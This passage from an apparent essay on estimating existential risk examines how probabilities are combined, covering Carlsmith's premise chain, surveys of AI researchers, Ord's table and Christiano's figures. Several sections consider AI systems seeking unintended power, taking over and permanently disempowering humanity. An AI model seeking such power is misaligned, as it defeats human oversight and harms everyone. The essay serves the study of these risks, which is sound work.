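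Bostrom also explains why very low estimates deserve suspicion. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake. If the disaster would have a one-in-10,000 chance given such a mistake, the possibility of a mistake adds one in 10 million to the risk. That is 100 times the original estimate, so nearly all of the risk comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong.

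Bostrom also warns that *good-story bias* may distort how people divide risk among the classes. Films and novels make dramatic stories feel realistic, but the sudden extinction of everyone makes a poor plot, so people may underestimate its probability compared with that of a disaster human heroes could fight. He thinks correcting for this bias would move probability toward the duller scenarios and possibly raise the total risk.

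Grey and Segerie list recent individual estimates of the danger from AI that range from below 0.01 percent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They note that people use "doom" variously to mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. Differences in definition could explain a gap between 10 and 20 percent, but hardly one this wide.

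Some people give a probability for a specific outcome. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction alone at more than 10%, according to CBS News (2026) in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Another method is to guess the probability of each step that leads to an outcome, rather than guess the total directly. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) does this with six premises about what happens by 2070. They concern AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking, and that make plans with a realistic understanding of what power would let them do. Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

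| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Probability that all so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of the systems seek power in harmful ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
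| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith multiplies six probabilities (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051) and rounds the product to 5 percent. This is the estimated probability of an existential catastrophe in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and permanently disempower humanity. It includes both extinction and futures with disempowered survivors, so adding it to a general estimate of extinction from AI would count some futures twice.

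The 5 percent estimate excludes catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power, and those in which badly designed AI ruins the future without seeking power. It also excludes pandemics, nuclear war and everything else unrelated to AI, so the other 95 percent of futures are not all safe.

The figure is a lower bound even for the kind of catastrophe it covers, because it leaves out cases such as someone building dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity when nobody has a strong incentive to. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In a May 2022 note, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

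Like the series of questions for Bostrom's 2013 scheme, the chain produces a partition, since every future either leaves at the first false premise or reaches the end. With Carlsmith's numbers, 35 percent of futures leave at the first premise, 13 percent at the second, and 31.2, 7.3, 8.1 and 0.3 percent at the next four, while the remaining 5.1 percent reach the end. Only the futures that reach the end have a known outcome. The group that leaves at the first premise includes futures in which humanity flourishes as well as any in which an engineered virus kills everyone before 2070.

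Carlsmith mentions two ways that multiplying probabilities along a chain of premises can make the final estimate too low. People may fail to imagine fully what the world would be like if the earlier premises were true. They may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the product. If he split one of his premises into three and gave the two new ones 90 percent each, his estimate would fall from 5.1 to 4.2 percent.

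The statistician Nate Silver seems to have made the first mistake in 2015, when he gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. As titotal describes it, Silver imagined six stages and gave Trump a 50 percent chance of surviving each, which gives 0.5^6, or about 1.6 percent, for surviving all six. But a candidate who survives the early stages has shown unusual strength, and is more likely than before to survive the later ones.

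To check for such effects, Carlsmith wrote a version with only three premises, whose probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent multiply to 4.6 percent. This agrees with the longer version, but it is weak evidence because he deliberately made his numbers consistent. When he tried low and high values for the six premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent.

### Three wordings of one question

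Surveys replace one person's opinion with those of many. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research project AI Impacts. About 15 percent of the people they contacted took part. Each respondent who received a question specifically about extinction saw one of three wordings:

| Probability of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Respondents | Median | Mean |
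|---|---|---|---|
| From future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| From human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| From future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Any extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, which the second wording asks about, is also extinction caused by AI advances, which the first asks about. The second probability therefore can't be higher, yet its median is 10 percent and the first's is 5 percent. Smaller groups gave the same medians in 2022.

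No respondent saw more than one of these wordings, so this doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent. The people who saw the narrower one might have been more worried to begin with. If the researchers assigned the wordings at random, though, the groups should have been similar. The 3.2-point gap between the first two means in 2023 is about 2.7 times its standard error (a measure of how much it would vary by chance), so chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

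The wording may explain the difference. Mentioning loss of control suggests a specific way for the disaster to happen, which may make it easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have read the question as asking what would happen *if* people couldn't control the systems, which is a conditional probability and could easily be higher. The slightly lower mean for the third wording is consistent with its time limit, which should lower the answer or leave it unchanged.

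All three wordings combine extinction with disempowerment, so no one can work out a separate figure for either from the answers. Later authors sometimes leave out disempowerment. Grey and Segerie, for example, report the mean of 14.4 percent as "extinction risk." *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly presents Ord's one-in-six estimate for all existential catastrophes as a probability of human extinction. An analyst who read either figure as covering extinction alone and then added one for disempowerment would unknowingly double count.

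*The Economics of p(doom)* also gives a figure specifically for human extinction or near-extinction. In March 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 5 percent, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Beard and colleagues note that nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction, so such a forecast depends on participants answering in good faith.

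The 2023 results are still the usual comparison. AI Impacts published a reanalysis of them in December 2024 and answers to questions about its methods in October 2025. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used an adapted version of the first wording with the audience at a Harvard event. The mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for the AI researchers. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and also mentions a change to the wording, the use of ranges such as 40 to 60 percent instead of free answers, and more than two years of progress in AI. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, but that result is about policy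 and can't be converted into a probability.

### Surveys that divide the possibilities

Nearly all of the 2023 respondents also answered a question that required them to divide 100 percent among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)." Grace and colleagues asked them to assume that machines eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people.

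The median for the worst category was 5 percent, and the mean was 9 percent. That mean is surprisingly low, given that the direct questions about extinction and severe permanent disempowerment produced means of 14 to 19 percent. Both outcomes would presumably count as extremely bad, and assuming that very advanced AI arrives should make them more likely. The comparison involves many of the same people, since each respondent answered two of the four questions. Some may have thought of disempowerment as merely bad. People may also give an outcome less probability when they have to divide 100 percent among five outcomes.

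Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) classified catastrophes by how they come about. The survey asked 75 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide their probability among several scenarios. These included a takeover by a single superintelligent system, both stories from Christiano's "What failure looks like," war, deliberate misuse, and a category for anything else. The researchers disagreed considerably about which scenarios were most likely, and many had little confidence in their own answers.

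The answers are conditional probabilities, so they can't inflate the total, which the respondent estimates separately. But the scenarios may overlap. If a general misuses AI to start a war, one researcher might count it entirely as misuse and another might divide it between misuse and war, so their figures for misuse wouldn't measure the same thing.

The research group MIT FutureTech divided risks by severity instead. It used the *Delphi* method, in which experts typically answer questions, see an anonymous summary of each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. For each of 24 AI risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. In one version of the exercise, they assumed that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and in another that companies and governments would take practical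 and affordable precautions.

This makes the categories cover every outcome without overlap within each risk, but outcomes from the 24 different risks can still overlap. Suppose the experts gave 5 points to catastrophic harm for every risk. Adding the 24 figures would give 120 percent, which can't be a probability. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 5 percent if the catastrophes always occurred together, and about 71 percent if they were independent (1 − 0.95^24). We can't tell from the experts' answers which assumption is closer to the truth.

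The top level is also much broader than existential catastrophe. It includes more than a million deaths, $100 billion of property damage, or a total surveillance state. Experts had to use the highest level that applied. The scale has a small gap because "severe" property damage stops at $10 billion and "catastrophic" damage starts at $100 billion. A cyberattack that did $50 billion of damage and no other harm would not fit any level.

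Even small changes in the severity threshold affect these probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 70 percent. Adding these figures to an estimate of existential risk would be a mistake, because most of the events they cover would be over within a few years.

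| Design | What must add up to 100% | What can still overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six premises | Futures, by the first false premise | The result and other estimates of extinction from AI |
| Grace and colleagues, direct question | Nothing | Extinction and disempowerment, which share one figure |
| Grace and colleagues, five kinds of impact | All futures with very advanced AI | Nothing, once a respondent settles what counts as bad |
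| Clarke and colleagues | AI catastrophes, by scenario | The scenarios |
| MIT FutureTech | Levels of harm, for each risk | The 24 risks |

### Averages that don't add up

Even if every respondent's probabilities add up to 100%, the survey's published medians may not. Suppose three experts each divide 100 points among extinction, collapse and dystopia, given that a catastrophe happens. The first gives 80, 10 and 10, the second 10, 80 and 10, and the third 10, 10 and 80. The median for each category is 10, so the medians add up to only 30. The means are each 33⅓ and add up to 100.

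If each expert's probabilities add up to 100 percent, the mean probabilities do too, because each class's mean is the sum of the answers divided by the same number of experts. Researchers often prefer medians because one person who answers 99 percent can move a mean a long way. But the medians from a survey may not add up to 100 percent, and when they don't, they can only be treated as rough shares.

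Multiplying medians is unreliable for a similar reason. Beard and colleagues give the example of combining a median probability of superintelligence with a median probability that superintelligence would cause extinction. With invented numbers for three experts:

| | Superintelligence arrives | Extinction, if it arrives | Extinction from superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
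| Second expert | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Third expert | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 9% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 25 percent, but the median of the experts' own conclusions is 9 percent. The error comes entirely from taking medians across the experts before multiplying, instead of multiplying each expert's estimates first.

### Why a longer list gets a larger total

Psychologists have found that people judge an event more probable when someone names its parts. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler asked one group to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes. The average answer was 58 percent. Others estimated the parts separately and gave 22 percent for heart disease, 18 percent for cancer and 33 percent for other natural causes. These add up to 73 percent, although they cover the same deaths as "natural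 causes."

Tversky and Koehler call this the *unpacking* effect. In their theory, people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is:

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Here s stands for support. Naming the parts of A reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the others more vivid, so the parts together usually have more support than A had as a whole. If "human extinction this century" has 5 units of support and "no extinction" has 95, the judged probability of extinction is 5 percent. If people judge extinction by pandemic, by war and by AI separately, each might have 3 units against 97 for its alternative. The three probabilities then add up to 9 percent, even if the questions specify a single main cause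 so that no future falls under two of them.

Subtracting overlaps would not remove this kind of inflation, because it isn't double counting. A sum higher than a person's direct estimate is therefore weak evidence that the classes overlap. To find out whether they do, an analyst would have to ask about the overlap itself.

Forcing the answers to total 100 percent keeps the sum from growing without limit, but the list still influences how people divide the total. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. People who saw the full diagram gave 7.8 percent to "all other problems." A second group saw a diagram that left out several major causes. By the first group's estimates, the second group should have given "all other problems" 46.8 percent, but it gave only 14 percent. Experienced mechanics made much the same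 mistake.

Fox and Clemen's *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) offers an explanation called *partition dependence*. People first give every option on a list an equal share, then adjust the shares too little. In five studies, Fox and Clemen found this bias with separate events and with ranges of numbers. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

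A simple formula describes the effect. If a list has *n* options, someone's real belief in one of them is *p*, and *w* is the weight they leave on equal shares, then:

stated probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × p

Suppose someone believes that extinction has a probability of 4 percent, and that w, the weight their answers give to an even split across the options, is 0.2. On a list with extinction, collapse, dystopia and no catastrophe, they give extinction 0.2 × ¼ + 0.8 × 0.04, or 8.2 percent. If the list divides extinction into four causes, it has seven options, and they give the four causes a total of 0.2 × 4/7 + 0.8 × 0.04, or about 14.6 percent. The total for extinction rises even though the person's belief is the same, both lists are partitions, and both sets of answers add up to 100 percent.

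The same formula could explain why AI researchers gave a mean of 16.2 percent when asked directly and 9 percent when they divided their probability among five options. If the direct question has two options, yes and no, a real belief of 5.5 percent and a weight of 0.24 give both means. This doesn't test the theory, because two adjustable numbers can fit almost any two results, but it suggests that the difference needn't reflect disagreement about the future.

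Most of this evidence concerns causes of death, broken cars and other ordinary subjects. Researchers could check many of those answers against facts, which they can't do for extinction. The effects may be at least as strong for existential risk, since Fox and Clemen found more bias where people knew less, and even experts know little about unprecedented events. But someone who has thought about these risks for years may have a settled opinion that a new list would hardly change. The experiments are good evidence about the direction of the bias, though we can't use them to calculate a correction factor for an estimate of, say, permanent dystopia.

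People may assign too little probability to residual categories. Bostrom's "Something unforeseen" has to cover every danger that nobody has thought of, yet it is one vague line in a list with several vivid ones. An analyst could ask people to estimate the unforeseen dangers first, or compare their answers to a short list and a long one.

### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates to estimate the probability of human extinction by 2100. According to the passage that titotal quotes, the median answer was 5 percent for extinction from any cause and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the institute first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked participants to complete the phrase "1-in-X." The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction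 from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

Five percent is 1 in 20, so the first estimate fell by a factor of 750,000. Titotal attributes this to *anchoring*, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen or thought of. The lightning example may have lowered the answers, but the percentage format may equally have raised those given as percentages, because people rarely say "0.00001 percent" and tend to choose whole numbers. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

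Grace and colleagues warn that a similar effect might influence the AI researchers in their own survey, though training in mathematics may reduce it. They also found that researchers who had thought more about AI risks tended to give higher figures, which suggests that more examples of dangers would not make their answers collapse in the same way.

The ratio between the two risks changed much less than the probabilities did. The median for AI was 40 percent of the median for all extinction when the graduates answered in percentages, and 50 percent when they answered in odds. These are ratios of medians, so they aren't AI's exact share of the risk.

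## What happens when the categories are added

Adding the probabilities of overlapping categories makes the total too high. The error is small when the outcomes are rare and unrelated, but it can be very large when they are likely and closely connected. Leaving a category out makes the total too low. In Ord's table from *The Precipice*, ignoring the vaguest entries would cause a larger error than ignoring the overlaps.

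### The rule for any number of categories

With two categories, an analyst subtracts the overlap once. With more, the corrections alternate, in what mathematicians call the *inclusion-exclusion rule*:

P(at least one) = (sum of the single probabilities) − (sum over all pairs) + (sum over all triples) − (sum over all sets of four) + …

The rule works because it counts every future exactly once. A future that belongs to four categories appears 4 times among the single probabilities, 6 times among the pairs, 4 times among the triples and once in the set of four, so it is counted 4 − 6 + 4 − 1 = 1 time.

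The full rule is impractical for a long list. With eleven categories it has 2,047 terms, including 55 for pairs and 165 for triples, and nobody has estimates for most of them. But the first terms are enough to set bounds on the true total. The sum of the single probabilities is an upper bound, and subtracting the probability of every pair from that sum gives a lower bound.

Two limits hold even if nothing is known about the overlaps:

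largest single probability ≤ P(at least one) ≤ sum of the probabilities

The total can't be lower than the largest single probability, because every future in that category is a future in at least one category. It can't be higher than the sum, because the sum already counts each of these futures at least once. The total equals the sum if no future belongs to two categories, and it equals the largest probability if that category contains all the others. (If the sum is more than 100 percent, the upper limit is 100 percent and some overlap is certain.)

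Dividing the sum of the category probabilities by the true total probability of catastrophe gives the average number of categories that a catastrophic future belongs to. If the category probabilities add up to 30 percent and the true total is 20 percent, a catastrophic future belongs to 1.5 categories on average.

### How large the error gets

In one hypothetical case, two categories have probabilities of 10 and 3 percent, which add up to 13 percent. In another, the probabilities are 40 and 30 percent, which add up to 70 percent. In the table, "strongly correlated" means that 80 percent of the futures in the smaller category are also in the larger one.

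| How the two are related | True total for 10% and 3% | Sum too high by | True total for 40% and 30% | Sum too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12.7% | 0.3 points | 58% | 12 points |
| Strongly correlated | 10.6% | 2.4 points | 46% | 24 points |
| Smaller inside larger | 10% | 3 points | 40% | 30 points |

When two categories are independent, the chance of both is the product of their probabilities, which is tiny if both are small. Adding 10 and 3 percent overstates the chance of at least one by 0.3 points, less than most people could notice in their own estimates. With 40 and 30 percent, the error is 12 points. Small errors can also accumulate over a long list. Twenty independent risks of 3 percent each add up to 60 percent, but the chance of at least one is about 46 percent (1 − 0.97^20).

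Independence is a strong assumption, though. A war between great powers could lead to the release of an engineered disease and also push governments to use AI systems they don't trust, so the two dangers would tend to occur in the same futures. Paté-Cornell (2025) writes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that analysts have to assess the dependencies among events as well as the uncertainty about each one. One danger can also prevent another, which makes the two overlap less than independent dangers would. For example, if a pandemic kills everyone in 2050, no AI system can cause a catastrophe in 2080.

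### Ord's table

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance that each of 11 sources would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Aird (2020) copied the estimates into a database of published figures. Aird's figures for the eight specific hazards match those Wiblin reads aloud to Ord in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). "Anthropogenic" means caused by people.

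| Source of the catastrophe | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
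| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |

The entries add up to 19.0 percent. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 17.8 percent, which is one minus the product of the eleven probabilities of avoiding each catastrophe. Ord's own total is one in six, or 16.7 percent.

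In the interview, Wiblin describes the one in six as the sum of the entries. Adding them gives about 1 in 5.3, which rounds to one in five. Treating the risks as independent gives about 1 in 5.6, which rounds to one in six. This match is only weak evidence of how Ord got his figure, because the entries are all round numbers. He calls the figure his "best guess" and may have judged it directly. Or he may have meant each entry as the chance that this source, and no other, destroys humanity's potential. The entries would then be mutually exclusive, their sum would be the correct total, and the gap between 1 in 5.3 and one in six would have to come from rounding.

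Whatever Ord meant, overlap can't matter very much. By the two limits, the total must be between 10 percent, if every other catastrophe on the list happened only in futures where AI also caused one, and 19 percent, if no two happened in the same future. His one in six implies that overlaps take about 2.3 percentage points off the sum, so the table counts the average catastrophic future 1.14 times. Nearly all of this overlap would have to come from the first four rows, since the other seven add up to only a third of a percentage point.

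Errors in the entries could easily be larger. Ord says that each could be three times too high or too low. If the AI entry alone were off by up to that much, the independent total could be anywhere from about 12 to 36 percent. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, also by Aird, finds even a factor of three surprisingly precise for such a subject. *A critique of The Precipice* similarly argues that the entries are judgments of plausibility that nobody can check against a track record, but it calls the book's mathematics for combining risks "very solid."

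*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticizes Ord for measuring the separate contributions of "quasi-independent" hazards when the real dangers interact. This is a reasonable criticism of the entries, but it doesn't show that their sum is too low. If each entry is right, interactions can only change how much the hazards overlap, and overlap can't raise the total risk above 19 percent. Interactions would raise it above that only if Ord had overlooked them when estimating the entries, for example by judging the danger of engineered pandemics without considering what a war would do to laboratories and governments.

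Ord's table lists risks by cause rather than by outcome. For nuclear war, he multiplies a 5 percent chance of a full-scale war by a 2 percent chance that such a war would end humanity's potential, which gives 0.1 percent. He explains the AI entry similarly, as a 50 percent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20 percent chance that they then lose control of their future. Each entry can include extinction, collapse and dystopia, so the table doesn't show how likely extinction is. Adding a separate figure for permanent tyranny would count some of these futures twice.

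Ord's "other anthropogenic risks" row partly breaks this pattern because it lists dystopian scenarios, which are outcomes, alongside causes such as nanotechnology and radical scientific experiments. If a government used AI to make its tyranny permanent, the result could belong both in this row and under unaligned AI. Aird also finds it unclear how much the AI row covers. Ord mostly discusses a system that seizes control, but he mentions deliberate misuse and a slow transfer of power to machines as further threats. Readers will suspect double counting if they assume he put these threats in both the AI row and another row, and will think the total is too low if they assume he left them out entirely.

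Ord also assumes in his total that people will respond to the dangers as they become more obvious. If humanity mostly kept ignoring them, he would put the risk at about one in three. Adding his AI estimate to another forecaster's business-as-usual estimate for pandemics would combine probabilities based on different assumptions about how people respond, and correcting for overlap would not fix this.

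### Christiano's estimates

Overlap matters much more in a set of estimates that Paul Christiano published in 2023. He wanted to separate several questions that people tend to run together when they ask about the chance of a very bad outcome from AI. Three of his answers were:

- a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover, meaning that AI systems that don't share human values or care much about helping people end up governing the world
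- a 20 percent chance that most people die within ten years of the development of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete
- a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within the same ten years

He divided the first two figures further. The 22 percent consists of 15 percent for systems that people build and 7 percent for smarter systems that those systems build. Of the 20 percent for mass death, 11 points come from takeovers and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism during a period of very rapid change.

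Those 11 points are the overlap between takeover and mass death. The chance of at least one of the two is therefore 22 + 20 − 11 = 31 percent, whereas adding the headline figures would give 42 percent. Assuming independence would also give too high a total, 37.6 percent, because it would put the overlap at only 0.22 × 0.20, or 4.4 percent. Christiano's overlap is two and a half times as large because he thinks takeovers are a major cause of mass death.

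Adding all three headline numbers gives 88 percent, which isn't the probability of anything. Dividing the futures into groups that don't overlap shows where it comes from:

| Group of futures | Probability | How many of the three figures include it | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, and most people die | 11% | 3 | 33 |
| Takeover, and most people survive the ten years | 11% | 2 | 22 |
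| Most people die without a takeover | 9% | 2 | 18 |
| The future is ruined in some other way | 15% | 1 | 15 |
| None of these | 54% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 88 |

The 46 percent already includes the other two figures. Christiano divides it into 22 percentage points for takeover, 9 for mass death without takeover, and 15 for other kinds of ruin, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments that nobody can undo. These groups don't overlap, because he counts every takeover in the first, whether or not people die, and only the remaining mass deaths in the second.

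By "most people die," Christiano meant that more than half of all people die, which could leave billions alive. In his breakdown of the 46 percent, he called the 9 points "extinction." He later said this was imprecise, because he had treated extinction and the death of most people as about equally likely in futures without a takeover. He also counted every takeover as a ruined future, though he thinks some might not be terrible. His takeover figure has no time limit, while his figure for deaths covers only those within ten years, but he thinks almost all of the takeover risk falls within that period.

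Christiano also said that his numbers are rough, and that he might give 50 percent one day and 33 or 66 percent the next. The difference between 42 and 31 is no larger than these swings, but it comes from counting the deadly takeovers twice. That is an error whatever figures he settles on, whereas he could reasonably change his mind about how likely a takeover is.

### Asking for the total directly

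Adding up the probabilities of different categories of existential catastrophe can give too high a total if the categories overlap, because some outcomes are counted more than once. A forecaster who estimates the overall probability directly avoids this error, but the estimate may still be badly wrong. The forecaster might forget a whole class of outcomes, or use a broader definition of catastrophe than the reader does.

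When the same person estimates both the total risk and the risk in each category, the figures can be checked against each other. A total below the largest category is a contradiction, and a total above the sum of the categories means the list left something out. Christiano's total of 46 percent, for example, is more than the 42 percent from adding takeover and mass death, so he must also give some probability to other kinds of ruin, however much those two categories overlap.

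A direct total between the two limits is consistent with overlap but doesn't prove it, because the unpacking effect can also raise the sum above the direct total.

### What a list leaves out

The opposite error is to add up a list that doesn't cover everything. In the 2008 poll that Bostrom cited, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 percent. The experts also gave probabilities for eight causes, whose medians Aird records:

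| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% |
| Wars, including civil wars | 4% |
| The biggest engineered pandemic | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 1% |
| The biggest nanotechnology accident | 0.5% |
| The biggest natural pandemic | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.03% |

These medians add up to about 17.6 percent. The list double counts at least once, because nuclear wars are also wars. Without the separate entry for them, the sum is 16.6 percent. The experts' direct estimate of the total was 19 percent. The list left out climate change, asteroids and anything unforeseen. If the medians could be treated as one person's probabilities, these omissions would account for at least 2.4 percentage points, and more if the other causes also overlapped. This is only a rough estimate, because medians don't have to add up to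 the median total even when the categories cover every possibility without overlapping. The double counting partly offset the omissions, so correcting only the double counting would move the sum further from the experts' own total.

Ord's table includes two large residual classes, "unforeseen" and "other" anthropogenic risks. Without them, the sum would fall from 19.0 to 13.7 percent. This drop of 5.3 points is more than twice the 2.3 points by which the full sum exceeds his stated total. Aird was surprised by how high these two entries were compared with the rest. Even if they were half as large, leaving them out would still change the sum by slightly more than the overlaps do.

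When a list names a danger but gives no number for it, readers can easily miss that a total leaves it out. In a 2015 report, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong tried to estimate, for each of 12 global risks, the chance that civilization would collapse permanently or that everyone would die. According to a passage that Aird quotes from Beard and colleagues, Pamlin and Armstrong thought that nobody could put a figure on two of the risks, the collapse of the global system and bad global governance in the future. Anyone who adds up the remaining ten in effect assigns these two a probability of zero. Bad governance is one of the likelier routes to a permanent dystopia, so the sum would be least reliable for that outcome.

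A total will also be too low if someone reads an extinction figure as total existential risk. A reader who counted only Christiano's 20 percent for mass death would miss the 11 points for takeovers that most people survive and the 15 points for other kinds of ruin, which together make up more than half of his 46 percent.

This mistake is easy to make with large collections of estimates. Aird warns that the figures in the database mostly don't estimate exactly the same thing, and that some are for extinction and others for existential catastrophe. An adapted copy of the database converts eight estimates of "total risk" into chances per century and averages them, which gives 18.2 percent. One of the eight is Ord's figure for existential catastrophe, several are for extinction, and one is the astronomer Martin Rees's view that present civilization has no better than an even chance of surviving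 the century. As estimates of existential risk, the extinction figures are too low because they leave out existential catastrophes that humanity would survive, and Rees's figure may be too high because a civilization that falls might recover. These errors may not cancel out, so the average isn't a reliable estimate of the risk of extinction, existential catastrophe or the fall of present civilization.

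### Turning an overlapping list into a partition

An analyst can remove the overlaps by putting the categories in a fixed order and assigning each future to the first one it fits. For three categories, the total becomes:

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B and not A) + P(C and neither A nor B)

Every future in at least one of the categories has exactly one first category, so nothing counts twice. Classifying all extinctions as extinctions, whatever else happened beforehand, is the simplest use of this rule, and Christiano's breakdown uses it with takeover in first place. The full procedure has five steps:

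1. Fix the time limit and the assumptions, such as whether governments respond to the danger, and use the same ones for every category.
2. Write a yes-or-no test for each category, including the borderline cases.
3. Choose the order.
4. Add a class at the end for catastrophes that fit none of the tests.
5. Estimate the first category, then each later one only for the futures that the earlier ones have left.

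Suppose an analyst's list consists of extinction, permanent disempowerment and value erosion. Of 100 equally likely futures, 9 end in extinction, 14 include permanent disempowerment and 12 include ruinous value erosion. These figures add up to 35, but some futures are counted more than once. People had already lost control in 6 of the 9 extinctions, and values had also eroded in 2 of those 6. Another 8 futures involve disempowerment without extinction, and values erode in 5 of them. In 5 more futures, values erode but people survive and stay in control. Another 2 futures are ruined in a way that isn't on the list.

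| Class | Futures that fit the description | Extinction first, then disempowerment | Erosion first, then disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Permanent disempowerment | 14 | 8 | 7 |
| Value erosion | 12 | 5 | 12 |
| Something else | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 37 | 24 | 24 |

Changing the order only moves futures between classes, so the total is 24 either way. With erosion first, the extinction class contains only 3 futures, although humanity dies out in 9. Anyone who publishes such a figure needs to give the order too, or readers will mistake the 3 percent for the whole chance of extinction.

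It usually makes sense to start with extinction, because it has the clearest test, and to leave value erosion until last. A dispute about values then can't affect the figures for extinction and disempowerment, though it can still affect the total.

Nobody can inspect 100 futures, so the analyst has to ask a forecaster a series of conditional questions. The first is how likely extinction is, and an answer of 9 percent leaves 91 of the 100 futures. The second is how likely permanent disempowerment is if humanity doesn't go extinct. An answer of 8.8 percent removes about 8 of those 91 and leaves 83. The third is how likely ruinous value erosion is if neither happens. An answer of about 6 percent removes another 5 and leaves 78. The last is how likely any other catastrophe is if none of these happens. An answer of 2.6 percent removes 2 more, which leaves 76 futures without a catastrophe. Each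 answer applies only to the futures that are left, so the total risk can't go above 100 percent, however pessimistic the forecaster is.

The procedure doesn't work on a published list that gives only the separate figures. From 9, 14 and 12 alone, an analyst can conclude only that the chance of at least one of the three outcomes is between 14 and 35 percent. But if the forecaster also says that people would later die out in 6 of the 14 percentage points assigned to permanent loss of control, the chance of extinction or disempowerment is 9 + 14 − 6 = 17 percent, and the range for at least one of the three outcomes narrows to between 17 and 29 percent.

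## Catastrophes with more than one cause

When a catastrophe has two causes, an analyst can count it under both, under one or, with some rules, under neither. Risks listed by cause can therefore add up to more or less than the total risk, even if every estimate is accurate. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters' estimates for separate causes added up to less than their estimate for all causes. On the website Metaculus, forecasts of what would cause a global catastrophe add up to more than 100 percent.

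### A pathogen designed with AI

Suppose a small group uses an AI system to design a virus deadlier than any natural one. The group makes the virus and releases it, and everyone dies. In a list of outcomes, this is an extinction. In a list of causes, it could go under AI, because nobody in the group knew enough to design the virus without the system, or under biology, because a disease killed everyone.

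Sometimes the category labels are specific enough to classify such a catastrophe. Ord's table has separate entries for "unaligned AI" and engineered pandemics. The AI system in this example did what its users wanted, so the extinction probably belongs under engineered pandemics. If the entries were "AI" and "biotechnology," it would fit both.

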